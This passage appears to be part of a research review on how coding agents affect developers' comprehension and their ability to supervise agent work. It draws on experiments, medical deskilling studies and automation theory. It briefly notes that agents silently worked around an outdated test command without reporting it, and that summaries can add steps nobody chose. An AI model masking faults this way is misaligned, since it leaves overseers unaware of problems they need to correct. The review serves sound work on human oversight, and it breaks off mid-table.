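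Unlike people using ordinary chatbots, which write whole programs, the students in the comparison group were closer to people coding by hand with a reference book. The experiment therefore compares having an agent write the code with mostly writing it oneself, not with using the chatbots that programmers normally use. Balepur and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because people told to work without AI often use it anyway. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people in the group without AI did so.

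The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered questions about their own code while seeing only short excerpts of it in the questions.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
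| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The agent users could barely recognise their own code on the second kind of question, where guessing would score 50%. That gap is the largest, but it probably matters least for supervision, because people naturally recognise what they typed and a supervisor can open the file. Not knowing what the code is for is more serious.

Agent users averaged about 67% and chatbot users about 84%, but the two groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is a large part of reviewing one. The averages therefore make the harm to supervision look more uniform than it was. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that the agent users understood how the game behaved without understanding the code.

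Next, everyone had 20 minutes to extend their game, for instance by adding a reset button, with only the restricted chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. The agent users scored roughly 4 percentage points higher, but the uncertainty ranges from 16 points lower to 24 points higher.

Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects that cancelled out. By their estimate, starting from better code raised the agent users' scores by about 18 points, and understanding it less well lowered them by about 20. This split is less certain than the overall result because the researchers could randomly assign the assistants but not comprehension. Something else, such as effort, might explain both good comprehension and a good extension.

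The researchers also looked for habits that went with better comprehension among the 27 agent users. Twenty-five had copied a requirement from the task description into a prompt at least once, and they averaged 65% for comprehension. The nine who had turned a requirement into a technical instruction, for example by naming the page element to update, averaged 74%. These groups overlap because one person could do both. Even when the analysis allowed for scores on an earlier web programming quiz, people who copied more and gave fewer technical instructions tended to understand less. But it is unclear which causes which, because understanding the code also makes it easier to write a technical instruction.

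The results for explanations conflict with Shen and Tamkin's. Six people asked the agent to explain the project, and they averaged only 64%. Perhaps people ask for a general explanation when they are already lost, or at the start, before the agent has written most of the code. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the highest scorers asked about code they had just received. Both groups were too small for either result to be a firm basis for advice.

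Comprehension also varied with how people reviewed the changes. Six people let some changes through by typing the next prompt, and they averaged 62%. Seven accepted changes file by file and averaged 78%, still below the chatbot users. These seven had also done better on the earlier quiz, so some of the difference probably predated the experiment.

Agent users rated their own understanding lower than chatbot users rated theirs, and across both groups these ratings matched the test scores fairly well. Most agent users still said they would prefer an agent next time. One agent user rarely reviewed the changes, despite knowing that skipping review would be "detrimental in the long run".

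### Finding planted errors

Reviewers need to understand code mainly so they can notice mistakes. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested this ability in 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each person wrote one short piece of Java alone and another with a chat assistant that used Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, with reasoning switched off. The experimenter then planted small errors in both pieces, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and asked the person to find them.

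On average, people were 20% faster with the code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the errors. Everyone worked both ways, so a difference in ability between groups can't explain this. The effect looks modest compared with how much better people recognised their own code in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues. Only 36% of the participants reported understanding their own code better. People who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task did significantly worse.

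Smaller experiments have had less clear results. In one by Qiao and colleagues, summarised by Oertel and colleagues, 15 people worked on an existing codebase. GitHub Copilot improved their performance but not their comprehension, though those who checked its output often understood the code better. In another, by Alakmeh and colleagues, 21 people showed no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. Experiments this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

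### Working habits before and after agents

Developers on a real project may take more care than people in an experiment, who have no stake in the code once they leave. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) compared the habits of 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they began working with agents.

After agents arrived, developers' pull request descriptions were 76.8% longer. All three measures of testing improved a little, and the amount of coding stayed about the same. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Taken alone, the change in reviews looks like a classic case of people growing careless because a machine does the work.

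But Awan also tracked 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, and their reviews had loosened too. The method is to subtract one change from the other:

effect of agents = (after − before, with agents) − (after − before, without agents)

Suppose comments per review fell from four to three among reviewers who worked with agents. If they also fell from four to three in the other repositories over the same months, the estimated effect of agents is zero, and something that affected both groups must explain the drop. Awan concludes that looser reviewing reflects a wider change in software development. That change doesn't explain the longer descriptions and extra testing, so they count as associated with agents.

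The subtraction depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed equally without agents. The control developers had no agents in their repositories, but they may well have used chatbots, or agents elsewhere. If AI makes reviewing less careful everywhere, for example because everyone has more code to read, the subtraction removes that effect too. So the study is evidence against the idea that adopting agents in a project makes its reviewers more careless than others, but it doesn't rule out other effects of AI on reviewing.

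The improvements also need some caution, because a longer description may not mean that a person took more care. Agents write many descriptions themselves and tend to write at length. These are also changes in habit, and a developer can review less thoroughly without having lost the ability to review well.

According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of public repositories with pull requests from agents that merged all of those pull requests without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. The analysis had no control group, so agents may not have caused the drop.

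*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people in open-source AI projects reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, typically by about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors more equally. It probably came mostly from a few accounts that submit many pull requests, rather than from ordinary developers checking less.

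### Doctors who used AI and then worked without it

None of the programming studies above tested whether experienced people lose an ability. The best-known evidence on that comes from medicine, in a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the screen during the procedure. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI system.

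Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 of these procedures (28.4%) in the three months before the system arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the fall an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences they had recorded.

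According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, the centres randomly chose which of the later colonoscopies used AI. The before-and-after comparison was still not randomised, because every "before" procedure took place in an earlier season, possibly with different patients. The study also had no control group of doctors who never got the system. If it had, a subtraction like Awan's might have removed much of the decline, or none of it.

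Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised other objections in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once the system was in use, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The centres may have made other changes to how they worked at the same time. Osmani also doubted that a doctor with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors had changed their habits instead. They might have got used to waiting for the marks on the screen.

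A Norwegian trial helps to distinguish habit from lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies done before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more.

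| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had AI is statistically significant, so Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting loss or gain. They point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A fall in performance may therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI.

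This trial isn't conclusive either. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The trial also used a less established measure, because doctors estimated polyp size by eye and didn't need a laboratory result. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both studies, told Lenharo that more research is needed to confirm that AI causes deskilling.

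The Polish conditions are probably more relevant to programmers. Someone who supervises agents every day rarely spends months without them, and is more likely to have to check something unaided between two assisted tasks. A drop in performance under those conditions would matter even if a long break would reverse it. But spotting a growth on a moving image is a very different skill from deciding what a language model needs to read, so the medical results are weak evidence of how large any drop would be for programmers.

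### How the studies compare

| Study | Comparison | What it measured | Meaning of deskilling it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Random groups | Quiz on a new library | Never acquiring |
| Bergh and Vassar | Random groups | Recall at once and after two days | Never acquiring, in part |
| Balepur and colleagues | Random groups | Comprehension and extending the code | None directly |
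| Oertel and colleagues | Same people, both ways | Errors found in their own code | None directly |
| Awan | Before and after, with controls | Habits in public projects | None directly |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Before and after, no controls | Detection without AI | Losing |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Before, during and after, no controls | Detection with and without AI | Losing |

The randomized experiments give the best evidence of cause and effect, but they are short and use small tasks. The studies of people at work cover months of real practice but leave more room for other explanations. Among these workplace studies, Awan's has the strongest design but measures ability least directly. It is therefore fairly well established that people understand code less well just after an AI has written it for them, and they probably learn less when they work this way. The evidence that experienced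 people lose abilities comes from studies with much weaker designs.

No study in the table could show that people no longer need a skill. The extension task in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues comes closest, since low comprehension seemed to hold people back, but the researchers had taken the agent away. With the agent, the students might have added the reset button in one prompt, and their poor grasp of the code might not have mattered until something went wrong. Experts had a higher success rate in Anthropic's session logs, which suggests that some knowledge still helps when the agent is present, but the logs don't show which kind.

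None of these studies measured the ability to choose, prune or check what an agent has in its context window. Awan came closest to measuring record keeping, but the length of a description doesn't show whether it includes the reason for a decision. Participants in the laboratory studies had hardly any context to manage. Shen and Tamkin's assistant could already read the developer's code. The game in Balepur and colleagues' study had three files, and agent users typed about six prompts each to build it, so they had little to prune. The researchers had also written out the goal and requirements in advance, which is why so many students could brief the agent by pasting them in.

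## Which context tasks can be handed to tools without weakening supervision

The MemoSync experiment compared people who left an agent's memory to a tool with people who could edit it themselves, but no experiment seems to have tested whether leaving context to tools weakens supervisors' abilities. We therefore have to rely largely on an older argument about automation and on studies of how people check agents' work to judge which tasks are safe to hand over.

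### How automation can weaken supervisors

The classic argument comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about people who oversee automated industrial plants and aircraft. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Designers automate everything they know how to automate. The operator gets what is left, which is mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails.
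2. Operators who no longer control the process by hand lose practice. People find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use, and this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so a classroom course can't replace it.
3. They also lose track of what the process is doing at the moment. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.
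4. They have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. By then they have less.
5. Watching is no substitute for practice. Even highly motivated people can't stay alert for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".
6. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand and can draw on those skills. Their successors can't.

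Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

### How well this fits context management

The summary in the earlier example left out the rule against regenerating the March files. A programmer who has always let the harness compact sessions may never have thought about what a summary can lose, and nothing on the screen suggests checking whether the agent still had the rule. It's hard to notice that a fact is missing without some idea of which facts the agent needed.

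Automation can also make a fault harder to see. Bainbridge describes control systems that compensate for a developing problem until it is beyond control, and recommends that automatic systems fail obviously. Coding agents also compensate for faults. In the pyflow experiment, they worked around the outdated test command and left it in the file.

People seem to check less when nothing looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, defective code that passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when highly confident. Some made only generic checks or never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, while others had the evidence and misread it.

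These defects were in code, and the experiment didn't compare people with different experience managing context. It supports the claim that plausible output discourages checking, but it can't show that automatic context tools make this worse.

The argument about taking over applies less well to coding agents. A pilot may have seconds to respond, whereas a programmer can usually stop the agent, spend an hour reading and undo the change. Bainbridge acknowledges that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. So it probably doesn't matter much if a supervisor has become slow at assembling context by hand. It matters far more if the supervisor doesn't suspect that any context is missing, particularly when the agent can delete email or replace files that customers already use.

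### Two programmers on losing skills

The software engineer Addy Osmani makes a similar argument about programming in *Agentic Skill Decay* (2026). He describes learning to program by guessing how something worked, trying it and finding out why it failed. With an agent, a programmer can finish a task without doing any of this, and has little reason to reflect when the task goes smoothly. Osmani counts choosing the right context as part of the judgement needed to work well with agents. If so, a tool that makes those choices takes away some of the programmer's practice at that judgement.

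How much practice a tool takes away depends on what the person was doing before. Someone who typed `/compact` twice a day and never read the result wasn't learning much from it. Osmani recommends practising how to make decisions, specify work, steer an agent and verify results, and programmers can practise all of these while a tool manages the context.

Jarett Malouf, an engineer at a large technology company, has coded for more than a decade. In *Stack Underflow* (2026), Malouf describes getting stuck almost immediately on the implementation in a coding test, despite being able to explain and even teach the solution.

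This is partly reassuring for a supervisor, because reviewing an agent's design depends more on the knowledge Malouf kept than on what was lost. But Malouf also pastes colleagues' technical questions into an agent and passes on the answers. Someone who does this routinely rarely uses the remaining knowledge either, so by Bainbridge's reasoning it could fade too. Both essays are personal accounts, so they show that experienced engineers worry about this loss but not how common it is.

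### The case for letting tools do it

One argument for automation is that it frees attention for more important things. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots reported planning in more depth during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, apparently because they didn't also have to fly the plane. In abnormal environmental conditions they reported planning in less depth, presumably because the autopilot was handling the conditions. A programmer who doesn't have to watch the token count could similarly spend more time on what the export is supposed to do.

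But people may spend the time on more work instead. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes research at one American technology company where employees took on more tasks and worked faster and longer after adopting AI, although the company hadn't required them to use it. *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Desikan, 2026) reports that Willison can run four agents at once but is worn out by around 11 in the morning.

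Another argument is that outside records are more dependable than memory. Willison warns that developers can no longer reason confidently about an application when they don't fully understand its core, and suggests that explanations produced with a model might help.

The MemoSync experiment gives this argument some support. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how far the agent had applied each stored note, and compared their answers with a model's rating of the finished code. On a five-point scale, MemoSync users were off by an average of 0.19 points, people with automatic memory by 0.42 and people who shared a text file with the agent by 0.38. A tool that shows how the agent uses its notes can apparently inform people better than access to the file.

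However, people can be informed without staying skilled, and the experiment didn't test what they could do without the tool. In the week-long trial that followed, six of the nine developers let the agent work for longer stretches as the week went on. The trial doesn't show whether they had good reason to trust it more or were getting less careful.

The most radical argument is that context management is a temporary skill, like managing memory by hand on an early computer. This is a good argument about the mechanics, since Anthropic expects people to curate less as models improve, and larger windows have already made some pruning unnecessary. But it doesn't apply to information that exists only in someone's head. Even a much better model can't know that the tax reports have closed if nothing it can read mentions this. If models make fewer mistakes, people will also get less practice at catching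 the ones that remain. Malouf asks about coding whether AI will improve fast enough to make up for what engineers are losing, and the same question applies here.

### Why people can't check everything

If people reviewed every decision a context tool made, they would keep practising the judgement behind those decisions. Unfortunately, checking is tiring.

Guangrui Fan and colleagues had 60 people do three Python tasks, both without AI assistance and with different kinds of assistance that used the same language model. According to CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts* (2026), a review of their paper, assistance lowered people's workload and helped them finish faster and more correctly. The researchers estimated how much checking people had to do from signs such as failed runs, rewritten code, pauses and switching between activities. The estimated amount of checking partly explained why stress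 and fatigue rose from one task to the next. Most of the experiment took place in a single session, so it provides little evidence about fatigue over months of work.

Assistance may not lower the workload when the task is to understand code. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that an AI assistant increased the workload, whatever the length of the code or the reader's experience. People still had to understand the code, and they also had to compare the assistant's output with their own understanding. Bainbridge mentions a similar result from 1980, in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made each decision themselves and then also had to check the computer.

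Reviewing can also fall on other people. Stack Overflow's *coding agents are giving everyone decision fatigue* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who produced seven times as much code as anybody else on the team. The code was good, but the other six spent most of their time reviewing it. Good reviewers also have to understand how a change fits into the wider system, which takes more effort than reading the changed lines.

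So people limit what they review closely, and they don't always choose the right things. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Such actions include running commands and reading files, which affect what enters the context window but may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices were more likely to do this, so awareness of the risks evidently isn't enough to prevent it. The respondents were volunteers recruited through social media and a paid panel, so the 61% may not hold for developers in general.

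Asking for approval of every memory, deletion and summary would probably produce the same habit, and several MemoSync users already wanted fewer requests.

### Where developers refuse to give up control

Many developers set their own limits on agents. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), one engineer describes removing an agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made unwanted changes. Another insists on reviewing each change separately and won't accept edits in batches.

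Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and didn't want AI involved in their work. They sorted 1,535 answers onto a five-level scale by the most autonomy each person would accept:

| Level | Who decides and who acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer does everything |
| 2 | AI suggests; the developer decides and does the work |
| 3 | AI may do the work, but the developer must approve it |
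| 4 | AI decides and acts unless the developer stops it |
| 5 | AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement |

Developers limited autonomy to level 3 or lower in 74% of the answers. The typical limit was level 3 for coding and testing, and level 2 for design, planning, mentoring and communication. Developers accepted more autonomy for testing, code review and security than for writing code, though they usually wanted the final say.

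Most automatic context tools operate at level 4 or 5. A harness compacts the context without the programmer's approval, and the programmer may not see the summary. That summary can drop a design decision or add a next step that nobody chose, and the surveyed developers generally wanted to keep control over both. The survey didn't cover context management itself, though, and developers might not mind automating it, since many would probably class it as routine.

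People were also more willing to give up required approval for tasks they found demanding. A one-standard-deviation rise in how demanding a task felt went with 20% higher odds of accepting level 4 or 5. This is a correlation between survey answers, so it doesn't prove that pressure makes people give up approval. If it does, supervisors will tend to hand over decisions when they have the least time to check the results.

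The survey covers one company, and people don't always behave as they say they will. But its results fit what Wu and colleagues found when they asked what would make developers grant agents more autonomy. More than half of the answers called for agents with clear limits or for actions that people can observe or reverse. Automatic compaction is hard to observe because the user doesn't see the summary.

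### The six tasks

Two questions help to decide whether to hand a task to a tool: would someone notice a mistake before it does damage, and does a person need the same judgement to review the agent's work? The answers below are inferences from the studies in earlier sections, because nobody has tested how automating each task affects supervisors' skill.

| Task | What a tool can do | What the person may stop judging | Do errors become visible? | Does a reviewer need this judgement? |
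|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Interview the programmer and draft a specification | Which goals and limits matter | Often, but a missing limit may not show up in tests | Yes |
| Instruct | Draft a file from the project | Where an agent would go wrong without help | Seldom, because agents often succeed anyway | Yes for the team's rules, no for descriptions of the code |
| Prune | Hide old output, use subagents, choose when to compact | What is clutter and when to start afresh | Sometimes, as repeated reads or broken rules | Mostly no |
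| Refresh | Find dead paths and contradictions | Which lines are out of date | Yes for a dead path, often no for a reversed decision | Only for decisions |
| Check summaries | Compare the summary with the history or the agent's next steps | What must survive | Often only after the damage | Yes |
| Keep records | Save transcripts and write notes | Which decisions need a reason, and what it was | Seldom, because an invented reason can look real | Yes for reasons, no for the log |

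Each task contains some clerical work and some decisions about intent. The clerical work includes counting tokens, looking up every path in an instruction file, checking that a test command runs at least one test, and saving a transcript. A program does these more reliably than a person, and most of its failures are easy to test for. A supervisor who loses the ability to estimate how full the context window is can still review the agent's work just as well.

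A person should make the decisions about intent, because the reviewer judges the result by them. A reviewer who doesn't know that an order must never change month has no reason to reject code that moves one to a different month. The reviewer also needs to know which instructions must never be dropped, why the team rejected an approach, and whether the file or the code is right when they disagree. A tool can list the candidates or draft the wording, but the person should be able to explain each decision without reading the draft.

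Pruning is the easiest of the six tasks to hand over, provided that prohibitions and decisions are stored where pruning can't remove them. Refreshing can be shared, with a script doing the search and the owner of each rule deciding what to do about the results. Checking summaries is the riskiest to automate completely. A checking tool can catch an instruction that is in the history but missing from the summary, and on a long session it may do so better than a tired person. But if the person never thinks about what the summary had to keep, nobody can notice when the tool misses something too.

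Drafting instruction files is only partly safe to hand to a tool. If the tool writes a description of the code, the programmer loses little knowledge, although the description may not help the agent. If it also turns every correction into a rule, the programmer types less but may no longer notice that the agent keeps making the same kind of mistake. Spending a few minutes each week reading the new rules would restore some of that awareness.

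Choudhuri and colleagues similarly distinguish toil from difficult work that builds judgement. They recommend deliberately automating the toil and protecting the difficult work, because when workload is measured only by volume, the two look the same and people are encouraged to offload both.

For the export project, this could mean letting the harness compact the context at any time, while a tool keeps a separate list of prohibitions, decisions and open questions. The programmer would need to approve only additions, changes and removals on that list. Reading six lines is far less tiring than reading a 3,000-token summary, and these are the six lines a reviewer needs. Wang and colleagues showed that a separate list preserves instructions much better than a summary does. No one has tested whether it also keeps supervisors alert, and people may come to approve six lines as carelessly as they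 approve commands.

### People who start with automatic tools

This division works best for people who already know how context goes wrong. A programmer who has seen an agent forget an instruction after compaction has a reason to check the next summary. A beginner who has only used automatic tools sees the agent usually succeed and occasionally do something baffling. Unless they find out that a summary dropped a line, they will probably conclude that the model is unreliable or that they worded the request badly.

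Beginners also lack knowledge to fall back on. Malouf could still explain the algorithm because of years spent writing code by hand. Osmani warns engineers a few years into their careers that "plausible code may arrive faster than your ability to judge it". Choudhuri and colleagues describe a wider danger, a "severed pipeline" in which companies automate entry-level tasks and junior developers never build the judgement they will need as seniors. Their survey didn't follow anyone's career, so this is a prediction based on theories of work, but it fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that people learned less with an assistant.

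Desikan recounts a case from the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, who taught a student team that could no longer make simple changes to its own product after seven or eight weeks. Nobody on the team could explain the design decisions. Storey calls this gap between a system and its developers' understanding of it "cognitive debt". Student projects got into this state long before AI, so the case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how much agents add to it. Automatic records could also hide the problem, because a project can have a complete log of decisions that its team has never thought about.

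Beginners may lose less than this suggests, since some of the lessons that longtime users learned no longer apply. Someone who got used to the small windows of 2025 may still clear sessions too often. Beginners can also learn from a good tool. If an agent asks which time zone determines an order's month, they learn that a brief has to specify such details. But people learn from a dropped instruction only if they find out about it, and current tools rarely report it.

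A clerical task can therefore be worth doing by hand for a while if you are a beginner, even if it would waste an expert's time. A beginner who compares a few summaries with the original sessions will see what kinds of information the summaries leave out, and can then leave most of the work to the tool.

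## Practising and testing the skill when tools do most of the work

Someone who leaves the clerical work of managing context to a tool still needs the judgement to notice its mistakes. No long-term study of coding agents seems to show how people keep that judgement, but airline pilots have faced a similar problem for decades.

### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. All had trained thoroughly in flying by hand, but only two still practised, even occasionally, without either the autopilot or the display that shows pilots how to steer.

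The pilots could still control the plane. When they flew arrivals without either aid, they strayed from 1 of 48 assigned courses and 5 of 48 assigned altitudes. Casner and colleagues describe these skills as a little rusty but largely intact.

Navigation was much worse. Without the computer that normally tracks the plane along its route, only one of the 16 pilots completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. The serious errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where the plane was or think about what had to happen next. Forgetting how to use the older radio equipment wasn't the main problem, since 15 of the pilots could still tune it.

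The pilots also had trouble diagnosing faults. The researchers secretly disabled the warning system and then made instruments fail. When the altimeter failed, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked another altimeter, and 12 left their assigned altitude. Pilots who sometimes practised such failures at work did no better, possibly because the training covers only a few familiar failures.

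About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots who thought about things other than the flight more often also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Actively following the flight may therefore help preserve the skill. But nobody had tested these pilots years earlier, so it may instead be that people who struggle to concentrate fly worse on the day. Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice or more active monitoring, though they aren't sure that people can get better at monitoring a system that rarely fails.

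For a programmer, steering probably corresponds to knowing commands such as `/compact`, and navigation to knowing which decisions still apply and what the agent should do next. If the comparison holds, a supervisor loses little by no longer typing the commands but may lose a lot by no longer following the work.

The comparison with pilots is imperfect. The pilots had mastered navigation before it was automated, but many programmers have never learned context management thoroughly. Programmers also usually have more time to work out what went wrong, and some of their older habits are no longer worth keeping.

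### Trials of ways to keep people engaged

In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested seven exercises that make people think before they get the answer, using 82 programming students. In one, the AI asked students what the next step should do before revealing the line of code. In another, students predicted the values of variables as the code ran. On a later test without AI, students who had done the first exercise averaged 58.3 points, compared with 31.5 for those who had simply received code with an explanation. With about ten students per group, even this gap wasn't statistically significant.

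The researchers then revised those two exercises, asking for more written explanations, and had 42 other students try both.

| Exercise | Average test score | Time compared with no exercise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 1.0 |
| Explain the next step before seeing it | 55.0 | 1.8 times |
| Predict values, then explain the code | 64.3 | 2.7 times |

Chance could easily explain the differences in scores, but not the extra time. Students' confidence matched their results slightly better after the step-by-step exercise (a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.16 without an exercise), but this is a small gain for nearly twice the time.

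Answering questions about an AI's plan is closer to what a supervisor does. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, a second had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

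People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those who answered the what-if questions, but neither group differed reliably from the control group. In one adjusted analysis, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so people's preferences are a poor basis for choosing an exercise.

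Asking programmers to make design decisions has produced better results. Aporia, an experimental code editor extension, asks yes-or-no design questions, such as whether authors may see who reviewed their papers. It keeps the answers in an editable list and writes tests for each one. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026), 14 programmers each added one feature to a conference system with Aporia and another with Claude Code. Afterwards, they described from memory the rules that their code enforced. One wrote that outsiders could see nothing, but the code let them open the papers. Descriptions that contradicted the code made up 4.7% of the total with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code.

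The programmers made about three times as many decisions with Aporia and didn't report a heavier workload. Every task lasted 25 minutes, so we don't know whether answering the questions would slow people down on a real project. The trial also doesn't show which of the questions, the list or the tests made the difference. Still, someone checking a summary needs this kind of knowledge.

A map of the project seems to help less. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) gave eight developers a live map of what each part of a program did, with the agent's latest changes highlighted, while eight others had only the chat. On questions about the features they had asked the agent to build, the map group's median score was 6.0 out of 16 and the chat group's was 5.5. The map group earned a larger share of its points on how the parts fit together and a smaller share on where the code was.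 It also kept up its pace on later tasks, while the chat group slowed by a median of 4.5 minutes. All eight people with the map admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them.

Feedback on what people missed looks more promising. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants completed three programming tasks, saw how their solutions had done, and then completed three more. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They weren't more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but more of them recognised the defect. No group went without feedback, so ordinary practice may account for part of the improvement.

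Claude Code has two built-in settings meant for learning. One adds explanations as the agent works, and the other leaves small pieces of code for the developer to write. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, nobody has evaluated whether these settings close the gap in comprehension. The software engineer Osmani recommends forming a hypothesis before prompting, predicting what might fail, and occasionally working through a problem by hand. This is sensible advice, but the results above are a reason not to assume it works.

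### Making context decisions visible

Another approach is to show people what a tool has put in its context. *VizCopilot*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes a chatbot for office documents that displays the whole collection as a map and highlights what it retrieved for each answer. Users can see what it passed over and drag a group of documents into the chat. In a test with 14 people, the display helped them detect and correct badly chosen context but was of limited help in verifying the answers. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't provide an error rate.

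*Semantic Commit* (2025) presents a tool that flags old rules or memories that conflict with a new one. In one example, a programmer tells an agent to squash its commits (combine them into one) before pushing a feature branch, and the tool flags an older rule about keeping each commit to a single change. In early trials with nine users, the coloured flags sometimes drew people's attention entirely away from unflagged items. The users also considered a missed conflict far worse than a false alarm, so the designers made the tool flag more. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help with conflicts the tool still misses.

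Other designs give users direct control. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal agent whose notes appear on a web page as ordinary files. Users can correct them, and the agent gets the corrected version the next time it retrieves the notes. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) sketches a context window that stays on the screen, where users can switch each item on or off, but this is only a concept. The MemoSync experiment also shows that people can have access to a file without knowing what is in it.

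| Feature | In current products | Tested on users |
|---|---|---|
| Display of what is loaded | Claude Code's `/context` command | VizCopilot, but for office documents |
| Editable summaries | Claude Code lets users edit saved memories; they can mostly only influence a compaction summary | MemoSync, for memories only |
| List of what a compaction dropped | Apparently not in any widely used agent | No known test |
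| Warnings about stale instructions | Copilot checks saved facts against the code they cite, but this doesn't cover instruction files | Semantic Commit, for conflicting rules |

A harness could probably show users which of their instructions a summary dropped. Salle and colleagues had one model list users' instructions and another check whether the next summary included them, and a harness could run the same check.

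### A test with planted errors

A team can measure how well its members spot context problems by planting some. Nobody has validated this proposal, which is loosely modelled on the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

1. Collect 20 finished sessions from the team's own projects, with the instruction file, the full conversation and a compaction summary for each.
2. Have someone who won't take the test plant one fault in each of ten sessions. In five, restore an outdated instruction, such as a test command for a folder that has moved. In the other five, delete a constraint from the summary, such as the rule against regenerating the March files.
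3. Have a second person check the other ten for real faults. Otherwise, a reader who finds a genuine problem will get a false alarm for it.
4. Shuffle the sessions and give each reader about ten minutes per session to decide whether anything is missing or out of date. Ask for the specific fault, the evidence for it, and a confidence rating from 1 to 5.
5. Count a find only if the reader names the planted fault. Count a false alarm if the reader reports a fault in a sound session.

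The score must count false alarms, because otherwise a reader who reports a fault every time would get a perfect score. The evidence helps show where the reader went wrong. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases with a silent defect, but only 35 cases included a targeted check that produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Participants misread that evidence in five of the 35. Confidence was a poor guide to success, since participants rated theirs 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect.

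### Six finds and two false alarms

Suppose a reader gets this result:

| | Reported a fault | Reported no fault |
|---|---|---|
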